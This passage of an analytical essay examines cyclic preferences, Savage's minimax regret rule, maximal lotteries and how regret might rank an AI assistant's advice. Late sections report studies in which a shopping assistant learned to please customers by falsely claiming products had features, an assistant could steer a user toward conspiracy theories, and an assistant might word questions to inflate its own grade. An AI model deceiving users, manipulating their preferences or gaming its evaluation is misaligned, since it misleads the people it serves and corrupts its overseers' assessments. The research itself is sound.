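They contrast cycles with the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of expected utility theory. People fall into it partly because they would be devastated to win nothing when they could have had a million for certain. That feeling is weaker with small sums, so if experiments with small sums still find the paradox, we can expect it with large sums too. With cycles, such experiments may exaggerate the problem. Birnbaum knew of no study that had properly separated true cycles from mistakes while varying the stakes,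 so this suspicion remains plausible but untested.

There is less evidence about choices like the student's, which don't involve gambling. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the moral choices of all 28 people tested fitted a single ranking if some choices were treated as errors, though the fit was poor when the researchers allowed only small error rates. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite several studies that found frequent violations of transitivity in choices between products such as sound systems and flights, and say the evidence is weaker for medical treatments. None of these studies measures how often people's preferences cycle when they choose university subjects or careers.

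### How much does one cyclic set of answers prove?

For gambles, the corrected estimates run from about 3% to nearly 20%. The higher ones mostly come from gambles designed to produce cycles, so the lower end is a better guide to ordinary choices. But a third of the people Birnbaum studied for 30 sessions cycled at some point, so a person whose preferences usually form a ranking may still cycle among particular options.

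Suppose that 3% of people have a true cycle among a particular set of three options and that everyone makes mistakes in 10% of their choices. If someone gives cyclic answers once, there is about a 20% chance that they have a true cycle. If they give the same cyclic answers when asked again, the chance rises to about 71%. An adviser who hears the student's cycle once should therefore ask her again before assuming that she will prefer another subject whichever one she chooses. If she gives the same answers twice in one afternoon, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation, but the adviser would have to ask on other days to find out whether the cycle lasts.

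## Minimax regret when no option is free of regret

A person who will have some regret whatever they choose may still be able to keep it small. Savage proposed a rule for this in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). For each option, find how far it falls short of the best available option in each state of the world, and note the largest shortfall. Then choose the option for which this number is smallest:

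$$\min_f \max_i L(f; i)$$

We can apply this rule, called minimax regret, to the three gambles that formed a cycle under regret theory. A pays 18 in state 1 and otherwise nothing, B pays 8 in states 1 and 2 and otherwise nothing, and C pays 4 in every state. The best payoffs in the three states are therefore 18, 8 and 4.

| Gamble | Shortfall in state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 | Largest, in money | Largest, in utility |
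| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5.28 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.82 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 7.07 |

When payoffs are measured in money, the rule picks A. The last column uses the gambler's choiceless utilities, which are the payoffs raised to the power 0.8, and there the rule picks B. The gap between 8 and 18 matters less to her than it would if her utility were proportional to money, so missing the 18 counts for less. Savage thought that money could replace utility when the two are nearly proportional, but here they aren't.

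### What the rule needs and what it ignores

To apply the rule, a person needs a list of options, a list of states, and a number for each option in each state, but no probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains that this makes the rule popular with planners. For example, a power station lasts for decades, and nobody can say how likely British households are to switch to hydrogen heating in that time.

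But the rule also ignores probabilities that people do have. With outcomes measured in money, it would still select A if state 1 had one chance in a million, although A pays nothing in the other two states. Savage's example from the 1950s is an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, even though most people at the time would have been confident that the engines would survive.

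The coin appears because Savage lets people choose at random between options and measures the regret of a random choice by its average. If the gambler picks A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, her average shortfall in money is 4.44 in states 1 and 2 and 4 in state 3, much less than the 8 she risks by taking A outright. After the draw, though, she holds either A or B, and her shortfall can still be 8 or 10.

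The rule compares shortfalls because choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff can lead people to ignore good evidence. Savage describes someone with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and costs 10 if it isn't. Suppose a free inspection gives the right answer 99% of the time. Someone who wants the best worst-case average payoff will throw the ladder away without inspecting it, because trusting the inspection costs 1.09 on average when the ladder is defective, slightly more than replacing it. But trusting the inspection has a regret of at most 0.09, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, so someone who minimises the largest regret will inspect the ladder.

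Anderson and Zachary also compare the two approaches by simulation, with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gives an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising the worst cost.

However, minimax regret depends only on the largest shortfall, so it can favor an option that reduces that shortfall slightly but does much worse in other cases. Savage discusses an example by Herman Rubin in which someone estimates how often a coin lands heads, and the penalty is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the fraction of heads so far, and the minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate's largest expected penalty is about 0.6% lower, but if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, its expected penalty is about 55% higher. Most people would use the obvious estimate unless they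 had good reason to think the coin was very nearly fair.

The rule seemed reasonable to Savage when the smallest achievable maximum regret was low compared with what the person might lose by other choices, because the person could then tell a critic that they had little to lose. The gambler can't say this about A, since a shortfall of 8 is large when the top prize is 18. Savage never claimed that the rule finds the best option, and by 1971, when he wrote the preface to the second edition of his book, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

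The rule doesn't get rid of cycles either. Suppose gambles X, Y and Z pay (8, 4, 0), (0, 8, 4) and (4, 0, 8) in three states. If only X and Y are available, the largest shortfall is 4 for X and 8 for Y, so the rule picks X. In the same way, it picks Y over Z and Z over X. Anderson and Zachary note that pairwise comparisons by maximum regret can form cycles like this. With all three available, each gamble has a largest shortfall of 8, so they tie. More generally, adding an option can change which of the original options the rule picks.

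### Settings in place of states

The minimax regret rule seems to fit context-dependent preferences well, because we can replace Savage's states with settings. For example, someone choosing regular working hours for the coming year might rate the options differently at work and at home.

| Hours | Rating at work | Rating at home | Regret at work | Regret at home | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
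| Staying late | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaving at six | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Going home early | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The rule picks leaving at six, the only option the worker regrets in both settings. At work they would rather stay late, and at home they would rather have come home early. Someone who wanted to be free of regret at least some of the time would reject this option. But the regret is moderate in both places, and a person who has to live with the same hours in both may reasonably want that.

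Settings differ from states of the world, though, because the worker will be both at work and at home on most days, while the gambler faces only one state and doesn't know which. We can therefore weight the worker's two settings by time, as we could with the singer's moods.

If we do, leaving at six is rarely the best choice. With equal weights, its average rating is 6.5, compared with 7 for going home early and 5 for staying late. It has the highest average only if work gets between 60% and about 64% of the weight. Below that range the worker should go home early, and above it they should stay late.

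The rule could instead be a kind of fairness, so that neither the self at work nor the self at home bears all the regret. Savage considered a similar use of the rule for groups whose members hold different opinions but must act together. He called it "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion counts the same however many people hold it. In the worker's case, a mood that lasts ten minutes a day would count as much as one that lasts all evening.

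The rule doesn't really avoid weights either. Statisticians often find the minimax choice by imagining a game against Nature, who picks the probabilities of the states to make regret as large as possible. Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that when this game has an equilibrium, the minimax choice also does best on average under Nature's probabilities.

We can find the corresponding weights for the worker if they can vary their hours from day to day. Their best plan under the minimax rule is to stay late one day in eleven and leave at six on the others, which lowers the average regret to 3.64 in both settings. The weights that make this regret as large as possible are 7/11 for work and 4/11 for home. So the worker chooses as if work deserved nearly 64% of the weight, but that figure comes from the ratings in the table, not from how they spend their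 week.

The choice also depends on which settings we list. Suppose the worker has one deadline week a year, when they would rate staying late 15, leaving at six 3 and going home early 0. If we add that week as a third setting, the largest regrets become 10, 12 and 15 respectively, and the rule selects staying late all year. Anderson and Zachary similarly warn planners that people who use a minimax rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

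### Comparing the scales

As with the married and unmarried selves, we can triple one set of ratings without changing the preferences they describe. If we triple the ratings made at work, the largest regrets become 10 for staying late, 12 for leaving at six and 18 for going home early, so staying late is now the minimax regret choice.

A rough comparison of the scales may be enough. Leaving at six is the best choice as long as a point at work is worth between 0.5 and 2.5 points at home, so someone who feels about equally strongly in both places doesn't need to know the exact exchange rate. They could also compare both scales with something whose value doesn't change between settings, such as by asking how much pay they would give up for better hours. That helps only if money matters equally in both places, and a person who cares more about their career at work may also care more about pay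 there.

Another possible repair is to measure regret as a proportion of the best rating in each setting:

$$\frac{\max_b u(b) - u(a)}{\max_b u(b)}$$

Database researchers use this regret ratio to choose a few items from a long list for a customer whose tastes they don't know. *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016) shows that units don't matter, because multiplying a utility function by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and the constant cancels. *Getting more from the skyline operator through restricted skylines, regret minimizing sets* (2022) gives the example of a list of cars in which converting engine power from horsepower to watts leaves the result unchanged.

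The worker's largest proportional regret is 100% for staying late, 40% for leaving at six and 60% for going home early. Leaving at six has the lowest figure, so it is the minimax choice. Tripling the ratings at work does not change this choice.

Unfortunately, proportional regret depends on where we put zero. Adding 20 to every rating at home doesn't change the order of the worker's preferences there or the differences in their strength. But staying late now falls short by only 10 out of 30 at home, so its largest proportional regret is 33%. The figures for the other two hours are still 40% and 60%, because those come from work, so staying late is again the minimax choice.

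Proportional regret works better when a score of zero has a clear meaning. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different ways of allocating donor hearts, and worked out how much weight those people gave to goals such as survival and fairness. Under the combined weights, the current American policy achieves 66% of the best possible score and a new one achieves 95%, so their proportional regrets are 34% and 5%. An outcome scores zero here if it achieves nothing on any of the goals, whereas there is no such obvious zero for the worker's evening at home.

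We could also set the worst option in each setting to 0 and the best to 1. This fixes the unit and the zero, and makes leaving at six the minimax-regret choice. But it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally in both settings. Someone who mildly prefers to stay late at work and desperately wants to be home by evening would reasonably reject that assumption. Zilberstein and colleagues also normalise the weights they infer to sum to 1. This is harmless for one person with one utility function, but when there are two, normalising them determines how much each one counts.

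### The least bad defeat

We can't subtract utilities to find the student's shortfalls, but we can use pairwise margins if she has them. Write *m(y, x)* for how strongly a person prefers *y* to *x*, with a negative number if they prefer *x*. The worst defeat of *x* is

$$\max_y m(y, x)$$

If a person has a utility function and the margins are differences in utility, an option's worst defeat equals Savage's shortfall when there is only one state. Choosing the option with the smallest worst defeat therefore extends Savage's minimax regret rule to people whose preferences cycle.

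The gambler's margins, calculated earlier from regret theory, are 0.46 for B over A, 1.94 for A over C and 0.09 for C over B. A's worst defeat is therefore 0.46, B's is 0.09 and C's is 1.94. B is the least bad option, although she slightly prefers C to it.

This seems a sensible answer, and it shows that a person whose preferences cycle can sometimes still have a basis for choosing. But it depends on the margins being unequal. If the student's three preferences are equally strong, all three subjects have the same worst defeat, and the rule can't rank them. The same is true of X, Y and Z, where every margin is 1.16. If the student can tell us only which subject she prefers in each pair, not how strongly, we also have no basis for ranking the three.

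The rule can also make a bad choice by picking an option that the person likes less than every other. Suppose again that the student could study geology, which she likes less than each of the other three subjects. If the margins in the cycle are all 1 and geology loses to every other subject by 0.5, geology's worst defeat is 0.5 and each other subject's is 1, so the rule picks geology. A person who minds only the single strongest preference they pass over might accept this, but it is hard to see why the student should.

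Averaging the margins avoids this, since geology's average is negative and the averages of the other three are positive. The Borda rule, an old voting method, similarly scores an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard way of training language models on people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, at least under ideal conditions. But for the gambler, averaging leads to a different choice. Her average margin against the other two gambles is 0.74 for A, 0.19 for B and −0.92 for C. A comes first because it beats C so heavily, even though she prefers B to A. If she was never going to take C, it's not clear why A's margin over C should count for so much.

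### Choosing by lottery

A third approach lets the person choose at random, with probabilities derived from a game in which two players each secretly name one of the gambles. The second player pays the first the margin by which the person prefers the first player's gamble to the second's. If the margin is negative, the first player pays instead. The table shows what the first player receives.

| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
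| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.46 | 1.94 |
| B | 0.46 | 0 | −0.09 |
| C | −1.94 | 0.09 | 0 |

One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. A player can't safely name the same gamble every time, because an opponent who expects it can name the one that beats it. Stone, paper, scissors has the same structure, and players avoid being predictable by mixing their choices.

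John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Every finite game of this kind has a number *v* such that the first player can mix their choices to guarantee an average of at least *v*, and the second player can mix theirs to hold the first player to an average of at most *v*.

In the gambler's game, *v* must be zero. If the first player had a mixture that guaranteed more than zero, the second player could use it too, because the game is the same from both sides. Both would then win on average when they played each other, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. So some mixture guarantees an average of at least zero against anything the opponent does. That mixture is a maximal lottery, a random choice that no option or other lottery beats on average pairwise margin.

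When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 0.09 between B and C, 1.94 between A and C, and 0.46 between A and B. Dividing each margin by their total gives probabilities of 3.6% for A, 77.8% for B and 18.6% for C.

We can check this by comparing the lottery with C. The lottery gives A 3.6% of the time, which beats C by 1.94, and B 77.8% of the time, which loses to C by 0.09. The expected gain and expected loss are both about 0.07, so they cancel. They also cancel when we compare the lottery with A or with B.

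For the student with equal margins, the lottery gives geology a probability of zero and each of the other three subjects a probability of one third. Geology is excluded because a random choice among the other three beats it on average. This avoids the bad choice that the worst-defeat rule led to. The lottery also produces an answer when the margins can't rank the subjects.

### After the draw

Once the gambler has drawn a gamble, she again prefers another to it. The lottery is unbeaten only until she knows the result.

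Random choice can make the final regret worse. If she takes B, she passes over a gamble she prefers by 0.09. If she uses the lottery, she passes over one she prefers by 0.45 on average, mostly because she might draw C, and she prefers A to C by 1.94. If she cares about how strongly she will prefer something else to the gamble she ends up with, she should take B. She has reason to use the lottery only if she cares more about preferring no other option at the moment she chooses.

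She would also have to stick to the result. After drawing C, she has no reason to pay for another draw, since the lottery doesn't beat C on average. But she would swap C for A if someone offered it, and if she is free to do that, the draw hasn't settled which gamble she ends up with. Savage saw a similar problem with his rule for groups. Two people might agree on a plan before they see some evidence, and afterwards one of them would wish "he could break his contract". Lim and Park find that researchers who choose a statistical method by minimax regret may likewise want to abandon it when they see their data. In those cases, people learn something about the world that might justify changing their plan or method, whereas the gambler learns only which gamble the lottery picked.

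### Should one person use a rule made for groups?

Maximal lotteries come mainly from the theory of voting. A group's preferences can cycle even when every member has an ordinary ranking, and its margins are easy to define. The margin of one option over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses similar margins to determine which AI systems people prefer for each kind of task. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies maximal lotteries to AI alignment.

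The mathematics also applies to a single person whose preferences follow Fishburn's theory, the close relative of regret theory. As *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) explains, this theory doesn't require transitivity. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Fishburn noted that the minimax theorem guarantees such a person an unbeaten lottery. The gambler's preferences fit this theory. If we treat the draw as one more uncertain event, independent of the three states, the 1982 formula compares the lottery with B by averaging the margins, just as the game does. So her own preferences make her indifferent between the lottery and each gamble.

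*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) cites a more general 1971 result by Hugo Sonnenschein, which shows that people with cyclic preferences still have an unbeaten lottery if their preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity means that if a person prefers each of several options to some lottery, they also prefer any random mixture of those options to that lottery.

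Convexity could easily fail for the student. She might think it absurd to choose a degree by rolling a die, and prefer each of the three subjects to the die roll. If her preferences were convex, she would then prefer the die roll to itself, because it is a mixture of the three subjects. Nobody can prefer something to itself, so her preferences aren't convex, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that she has an unbeaten lottery.

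Some reasons for using lotteries also apply only to groups. If half the members of a group want one thing and half want another, drawing lots treats them equally. The student is one person, so this reason doesn't apply to her, except perhaps as fairness between her different moods. Savage points out that an individual with a utility function never needs to randomise, because the average of several utilities can't be higher than the highest of them. The student therefore has a case for a lottery only because she has no such function.

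Other arguments for maximal lotteries carry over better from groups to a single person. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that two conditions, together with some basic requirements, single out maximal lotteries. One condition is that if two groups would each accept the same lottery, they should also accept it when they combine. This makes sense for a person whose cycle comes from several moods or considerations, such as the buyer of Christmas ornaments who compared the boxes by red, green and blue balls. It is harder to apply to someone who has the three preferences without separate moods or considerations behind them.

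The second condition is that adding variants of one option shouldn't change the chances of the others. If the university splits physics into two courses that compare with the other subjects in the same way, the student's chance of studying philosophy should still be one third. It would fall to a quarter if she drew lots equally among the four courses. This condition seems as reasonable for one person as for a group.

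How often the person has to choose also matters. Brandl and colleagues think that lotteries suit small, repeated decisions, such as where a group of colleagues should have lunch, much better than rare and important ones. They add that we can read the probabilities as shares of time or money. If the student doesn't want to roll a die, she could take a joint degree and spend a third of her time on each subject. This could be worse than the lottery, because a third of a physics degree may not get her as far as the quantum theory that attracted her, or better, because the three subjects may go well together. She should therefore treat the joint degree as a fourth option and compare it with the others.

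An individual's margins are also harder to obtain. If we ask someone to choose many times, we can estimate the margin by subtracting how often they choose *x* over *y* from how often they choose *y* over *x*. But these frequencies reflect carelessness as well as strength of preference. In the gambler's case, C beats B by so little that a small error could reverse the preference. B would then beat both others, there would be no cycle, and the maximal lottery would pick B every time. The advice would hardly change, since the original lottery already picks B more than three quarters of the time.

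### When the true preferences are merely unknown

Computer scientists also use minimax regret to learn what people want. In a method associated with Craig Boutilier, a system choosing for a user starts with every utility function consistent with what it knows about the user. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the maximum regret of a decision as the most the user could lose, under any of these functions, compared with the best decision for them. The system finds the decision with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is still too high, it asks the user a question and rules out the functions that don't fit the answer. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes how such a system can continue until it can recommend something close to the best decision.

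The table of working hours can illustrate this if we suppose that the worker has a single utility function and the system knows only that it is one of the two rating columns. The calculation is the same as before, so the system provisionally recommends leaving at six, with a maximum regret of 4. It then asks whether the worker would rather stay late or go home early. If the answer is to stay late, that rules out the second column, and the system recommends staying late, with no regret. One question was enough because the regret came from the system's uncertainty about which column was right.

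The original worker really has both sets of ratings. If the system asks at the office, the worker will say that staying late is better, and if it asks in the evening, the worker will say the opposite. No single utility function fits both answers. A system that asks only once will find a function that fits that answer and wrongly conclude that the regret is gone.

Real systems usually allow for mistakes. Zilberstein and colleagues, who asked each participant about 40 questions, assume that every participant has a true set of weights and that each answer agrees with them up to a margin of error δ. If someone says that *x* is better than *y*, the system infers that *x* is worse by at most δ. Given both of the worker's answers, such a system would infer that staying late and going home early differ by at most δ, so the worker hardly cares which they do. But the worker cares a good deal in both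 settings, by 6 points at work and by 10 at home.

The same thing happens with the student's cycle. In any utility function, the differences between physics and philosophy, philosophy and political science, and political science and physics add up to zero. If her answers rule out any difference below −δ, then none can be above 2δ. So the system would treat the three subjects as nearly equal, even if she feels strongly about every pair.

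For people like these, the system would have to keep several utility functions, or a set of margins, as a description of the user and not just as candidates to narrow down. It could still learn how strong each preference is and how long each mood lasts by asking the worker at different times of day, and questions about pay might help compare the two scales. But if the ratings in the table are accurate and the worker must keep the same hours every day, no further question will bring the largest regret below 4.

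## Can regret rank what an assistant does?

A regret score can seem useless for judging an assistant that helps someone like the student, because whichever subject it recommends, she would rather study another. A sceptic could argue that we can't use her regret to tell good advice from bad, since both leave her with some.

We can still rank an assistant's actions by regret when every action leads to some regret, as long as the amounts differ. Similarly, we can rank routes to an airport by how long they take, even though every route takes some time.

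The sceptic is right about structural regret, which is all or nothing and applies equally to every option in a cycle, but measured regret varies in size. If the gambler with cyclic preferences takes B, she passes over a gamble she prefers by only 0.09, but if she takes C, she passes over one she prefers by 1.94. An assistant that recommends C therefore serves her much worse than one that recommends B.

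Sometimes we can rank options without knowing how strong the preferences are. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) concerns algorithms that learn which options are best by comparing them in pairs. Most earlier work measured regret against an option that beats every other, but such an option may not exist. The paper instead scores each option by the share of the others it beats, and measures regret as the shortfall from the highest score. Suppose the student can also study geology, which she likes less than the other three subjects. Physics, philosophy and political science each beat two of their three rivals and geology beats none, so geology has a regret of 2/3 and the others have none.

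### Regret above the least attainable

It would be unfair to blame an assistant for regret that nobody could have prevented. Let *r(a)* be the measured regret that action *a* leaves, and subtract the smallest regret that any action open to the assistant would have left:

$$E(a) = r(a) - \min_b r(b)$$

We can call *E(a)* the excess regret. For a single person, it ranks actions as total regret does, because we subtract the same number from each. It makes a difference when we compare assistants that serve different people. The office worker who wants to stay late when at work and to have come home early when at home has a largest regret of at least 4, whatever the assistant suggests, and suggesting leaving at six keeps it to 4. Suppose a colleague wants the same hours in both places, and another assistant suggests hours that give the colleague a regret of 3. The second assistant has the lower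 total regret, but its excess is 3 and the first assistant's is 0, so only the second could have done better.

The least attainable regret depends on everything the assistant could have done, including asking questions. Suppose it has to book one of two non-refundable holidays without knowing which the user prefers, and booking the wrong one would give a regret of 10. Both bookings have a largest regret of 10, so neither has any excess. If the assistant had time to ask first, the least attainable regret would be 0, and booking without asking would have an excess of 10. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that a robot often can't meaningfully reduce its worst-case regret if it has to make an irreversible decision early, even if the person can later tell it what they want.

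When preferences cycle, the result also depends on how we measure *r(a)*. We could use the worst defeat, or the margin by which the person prefers the maximal lottery. The two measures give very different results:

| Recommendation | Worst defeat | Shortfall against the maximal lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambler: A | 0.46 | 0 |
| Gambler: B | 0.09 | 0 |
| Gambler: C | 1.94 | 0 |
| Student: physics, philosophy or political science | 1 | 0 |
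| Student: geology | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gambler has no regret relative to the lottery, whichever gamble she takes, so the sceptic's starting point is false. But this measure can't distinguish B from C, because any option the lottery might select does exactly as well as the lottery on average. Ranking options by their worst defeat separates the gambles but wrongly favours geology for the student. We could use both measures, first excluding any option the lottery beats and then choosing the remaining option with the smallest worst defeat. This selects B for the gambler and excludes geology for the student.

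*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), which calls the maximal lottery a von Neumann winner, argues for it over counting wins, partly because duplicate options distort the count. If physics is split into two identical courses, political science has the most wins, so recommending philosophy now carries some regret, although the student's view of philosophy hasn't changed.

### Where the ranking breaks down

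If the student's three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, the three subjects tie on all of these measures, so her adviser can recommend any of them without leaving her with more regret than necessary. To choose among them, the adviser needs a reason other than the student's regret, such as which subject would be easiest to leave if her preferences changed.

Uncertainty about how much each setting should count is a more serious problem. If the worker's ratings at work have weight *w* and those at home have weight 1 − *w*, the average regret is 10(1 − *w*) for staying late, 3 + *w* for leaving at six and 6*w* for going home early. At a weight of 40%, going home early is best, leaving at six is second and staying late is worst. At 70%, the order is reversed. An assistant that knows only that the weight is between 40% and 70% can't rank any two of the options.

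Regret can still rule out some bad suggestions. Suppose a split shift has a regret of 5 at work and 7 at home, while leaving at six has a regret of 4 at work and 3 at home. The split shift is the worse suggestion because its regret is higher in both places, whatever the weights are and even if we can't compare the two scales.

The third kind of failure arises when the assistant's action changes the preferences we use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he always would if the assistant turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Both policies have zero regret if we judge each by the preferences Bob ends up with. If we use his present preferences, only leaving him alone has zero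 regret, and if we use the conspiracy theorist's, only exposing him does.

Before regret can rank the assistant's actions here, we have to decide which of Bob's selves should judge. Most people would say his present preferences should decide, but that doesn't follow from the mathematics. If the assistant were introducing him to opera, which he would hate at first and later love, the numbers could be identical and many people would think better of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that retelling such an example without changing its structure can make the influence seem desirable.

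### Three baselines

Measuring regret requires a baseline, even for someone with an ordinary ranking. Suppose an assistant suggests a restaurant worth 7 to a diner who would have picked one worth 5 without help, and the best restaurant in town is worth 10. The suggestion is 3 worse than the best option but 2 better than what the diner would have picked alone. If we ask the diner the next day, they will probably say they were happy with it, unless they have heard about the better place.

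The best available option is the right baseline for measuring how much better the assistant could have done. It is a poor test of whether the assistant did harm, because almost any help falls short of the best. When preferences cycle, there may be no best option, so the baseline has to be the lowest achievable regret instead.

What the person would have chosen alone is a better baseline for harm, though we usually have to guess what that was. This baseline also causes trouble when preferences cycle. Suppose the student would have taken physics, but she prefers political science to physics, philosophy to political science, and physics to philosophy. An assistant could suggest political science, then philosophy, then physics, and she would prefer each suggestion to her current plan. It could claim three improvements even though she ends up taking physics, as she would have alone. To prevent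 this, we would have to fix the baseline before the first suggestion and compare only the final result with it.

The person's later report requires no guess about what would have happened, and it can reflect how things turned out. But people can report regret only about what they have noticed, and the assistant may have influenced how they see it.

### A regret ceiling for simulated travellers

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) tested a regret rule on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city. Each day after work, the travellers choose a leisure activity, such as visiting a museum or a café, and may accept a recommender's suggestion about where to go. The utility of a trip is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of travelling there. The simulation ran for 60 days, and the recommender used the first 59 to learn about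 the travellers.

The regret rule blocks any suggestion whose expected regret is above a ceiling. If no suggestion passes, the recommender offers nothing and the traveller chooses alone. Uğurel and Yabe compared the rule with an ordinary recommender, one that checks only whether a trip is likely enough to be worth making, and an "oracle" that is given each traveller's true preferences.

| Recommender | Mean utility | Worse off than choosing alone | Better off |
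| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.052 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| With a regret ceiling | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| With a check that the trip is worthwhile | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The regret ceiling raised mean utility well above that of the ordinary recommender and left fewer travellers worse off. Even the oracle left 27.8% worse off, partly because it didn't allow for congestion. If we treat that figure as a rough floor, the regret ceiling cut the excess over it from 11.9 percentage points to 3.5, a much larger proportional drop than in the total share left worse off.

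Much of the benefit may come from withholding bad suggestions by any reasonable method, rather than from using regret in particular. The simpler check, which compares a trip only with staying at home, does almost as well. The difference in mean utility between the two is 0.011, while the results for each varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.035.

The best ceiling was a loose one, at the 95th percentile of the regrets under the ordinary recommender. Ceilings at the 50th to 70th percentiles did worse because they blocked too many suggestions, and travellers who chose alone did poorly. For example, suppose suggestions are worth 0.30 on average and a traveller's own choices 0.05. A recommender that makes a suggestion 80% of the time produces an average of 0.25. If a stricter ceiling raises the value of suggestions to 0.35 but allows them only 40% of the time, the average falls to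 0.17.

The choice of baseline may also play a part. Uğurel and Yabe introduce the rule as a comparison with the best alternative the traveller would have chosen independently, but their formula uses the best option overall:

$$R_{ik} = \max_{j} U_{ij} - U_{ik}$$

Here *U<sub>ik</sub>* is the utility of activity *k* to traveller *i*. Suppose the recommender has only one suggestion, worth 7, for a traveller who would otherwise go somewhere worth 5, and the best place in the city is worth 9. The formula gives the suggestion a regret of 9 − 7 = 2, so a ceiling of 1 blocks it and she goes to the place worth 5. By contrast, the percentages of travellers left worse off use each traveller's own choice as the baseline, since rerunning the simulation without a recommender can show what that choice would be.

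### Asking people afterwards

A person's first impression of an assistant can be badly misleading. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two shopping assistants built from the same small language model. They trained one on ratings given at the end of each conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the right resolution. Another language model supplied the training ratings.

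Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant out of 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, which was how the study measured regret.

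| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.23 |

The assistants received similar first ratings, but their regret rates differed widely. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to please customers, sometimes by claiming that products had features they lacked. This is good evidence that regret can rank assistants when a person's aim is fixed and their later report reflects a fact they were missing at first.

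Later reports also depend on how we ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle collecting coins and driving to a goal. They first trained some people to compare clips by regret, meaning how far the driving fell short of the best possible, and others to compare them by the total reward in each clip. The training moved people's answers close to the standard they had learned, although the goals of the game were the same. In some cases, changing only the wording of the question also moved answers.

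People may have firmer views about their own purchases than about a vehicle in a game. But an assistant that chooses how to word questions about its own performance has some control over its grade, so someone else should write them.

### What these studies leave untested

Each simulated traveller has a single utility function, and Liang and colleagues gave each shopper a single fixed requirement. So neither study shows how a regret score would work for people whose preferences cycle or change with the setting.

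The travel rule would probably need changing. Suppose a traveller's preferences over three cafés form a cycle, and we measure regret by the worst defeat. If all three margins are above the ceiling, the recommender will withhold all three cafés. She will then choose one herself and have the same regret as if the recommender had suggested it. The rule would deny help to the people who can't avoid regret, even when the recommender could steer them away from a worse fourth café. A ceiling on excess regret would avoid this.

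The shopping measure has a different limitation. A buyer deciding whether to keep a television compares it with a refund. Someone with a cycle over three televisions might prefer each of them to a refund, so they would keep whichever one they bought while wishing they had bought another. The regret rate would then be zero. If we asked instead whether they would rather have a different television, they would say yes every time, however good the advice was. To learn anything useful, we would have to ask how much they would give up to switch.

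If someone's preferences depend on the setting, it also matters when they are asked about regret. The worker who follows an assistant's advice to stay late will report no regret at the office and a lot at home. An experiment that asks each person only once would miss one of these answers.

### Regret after deferring to an AI

People's later messages to an assistant provide some evidence from outside experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

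Researchers usually can't see a person's values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues treat expressions of regret as one sign that the person acted, or made a judgment, out of line with those values. For example, a user might write that they can't believe they listened to the assistant.

They found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. In one group of around 50 cases, people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The true rate is probably higher, because a person who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

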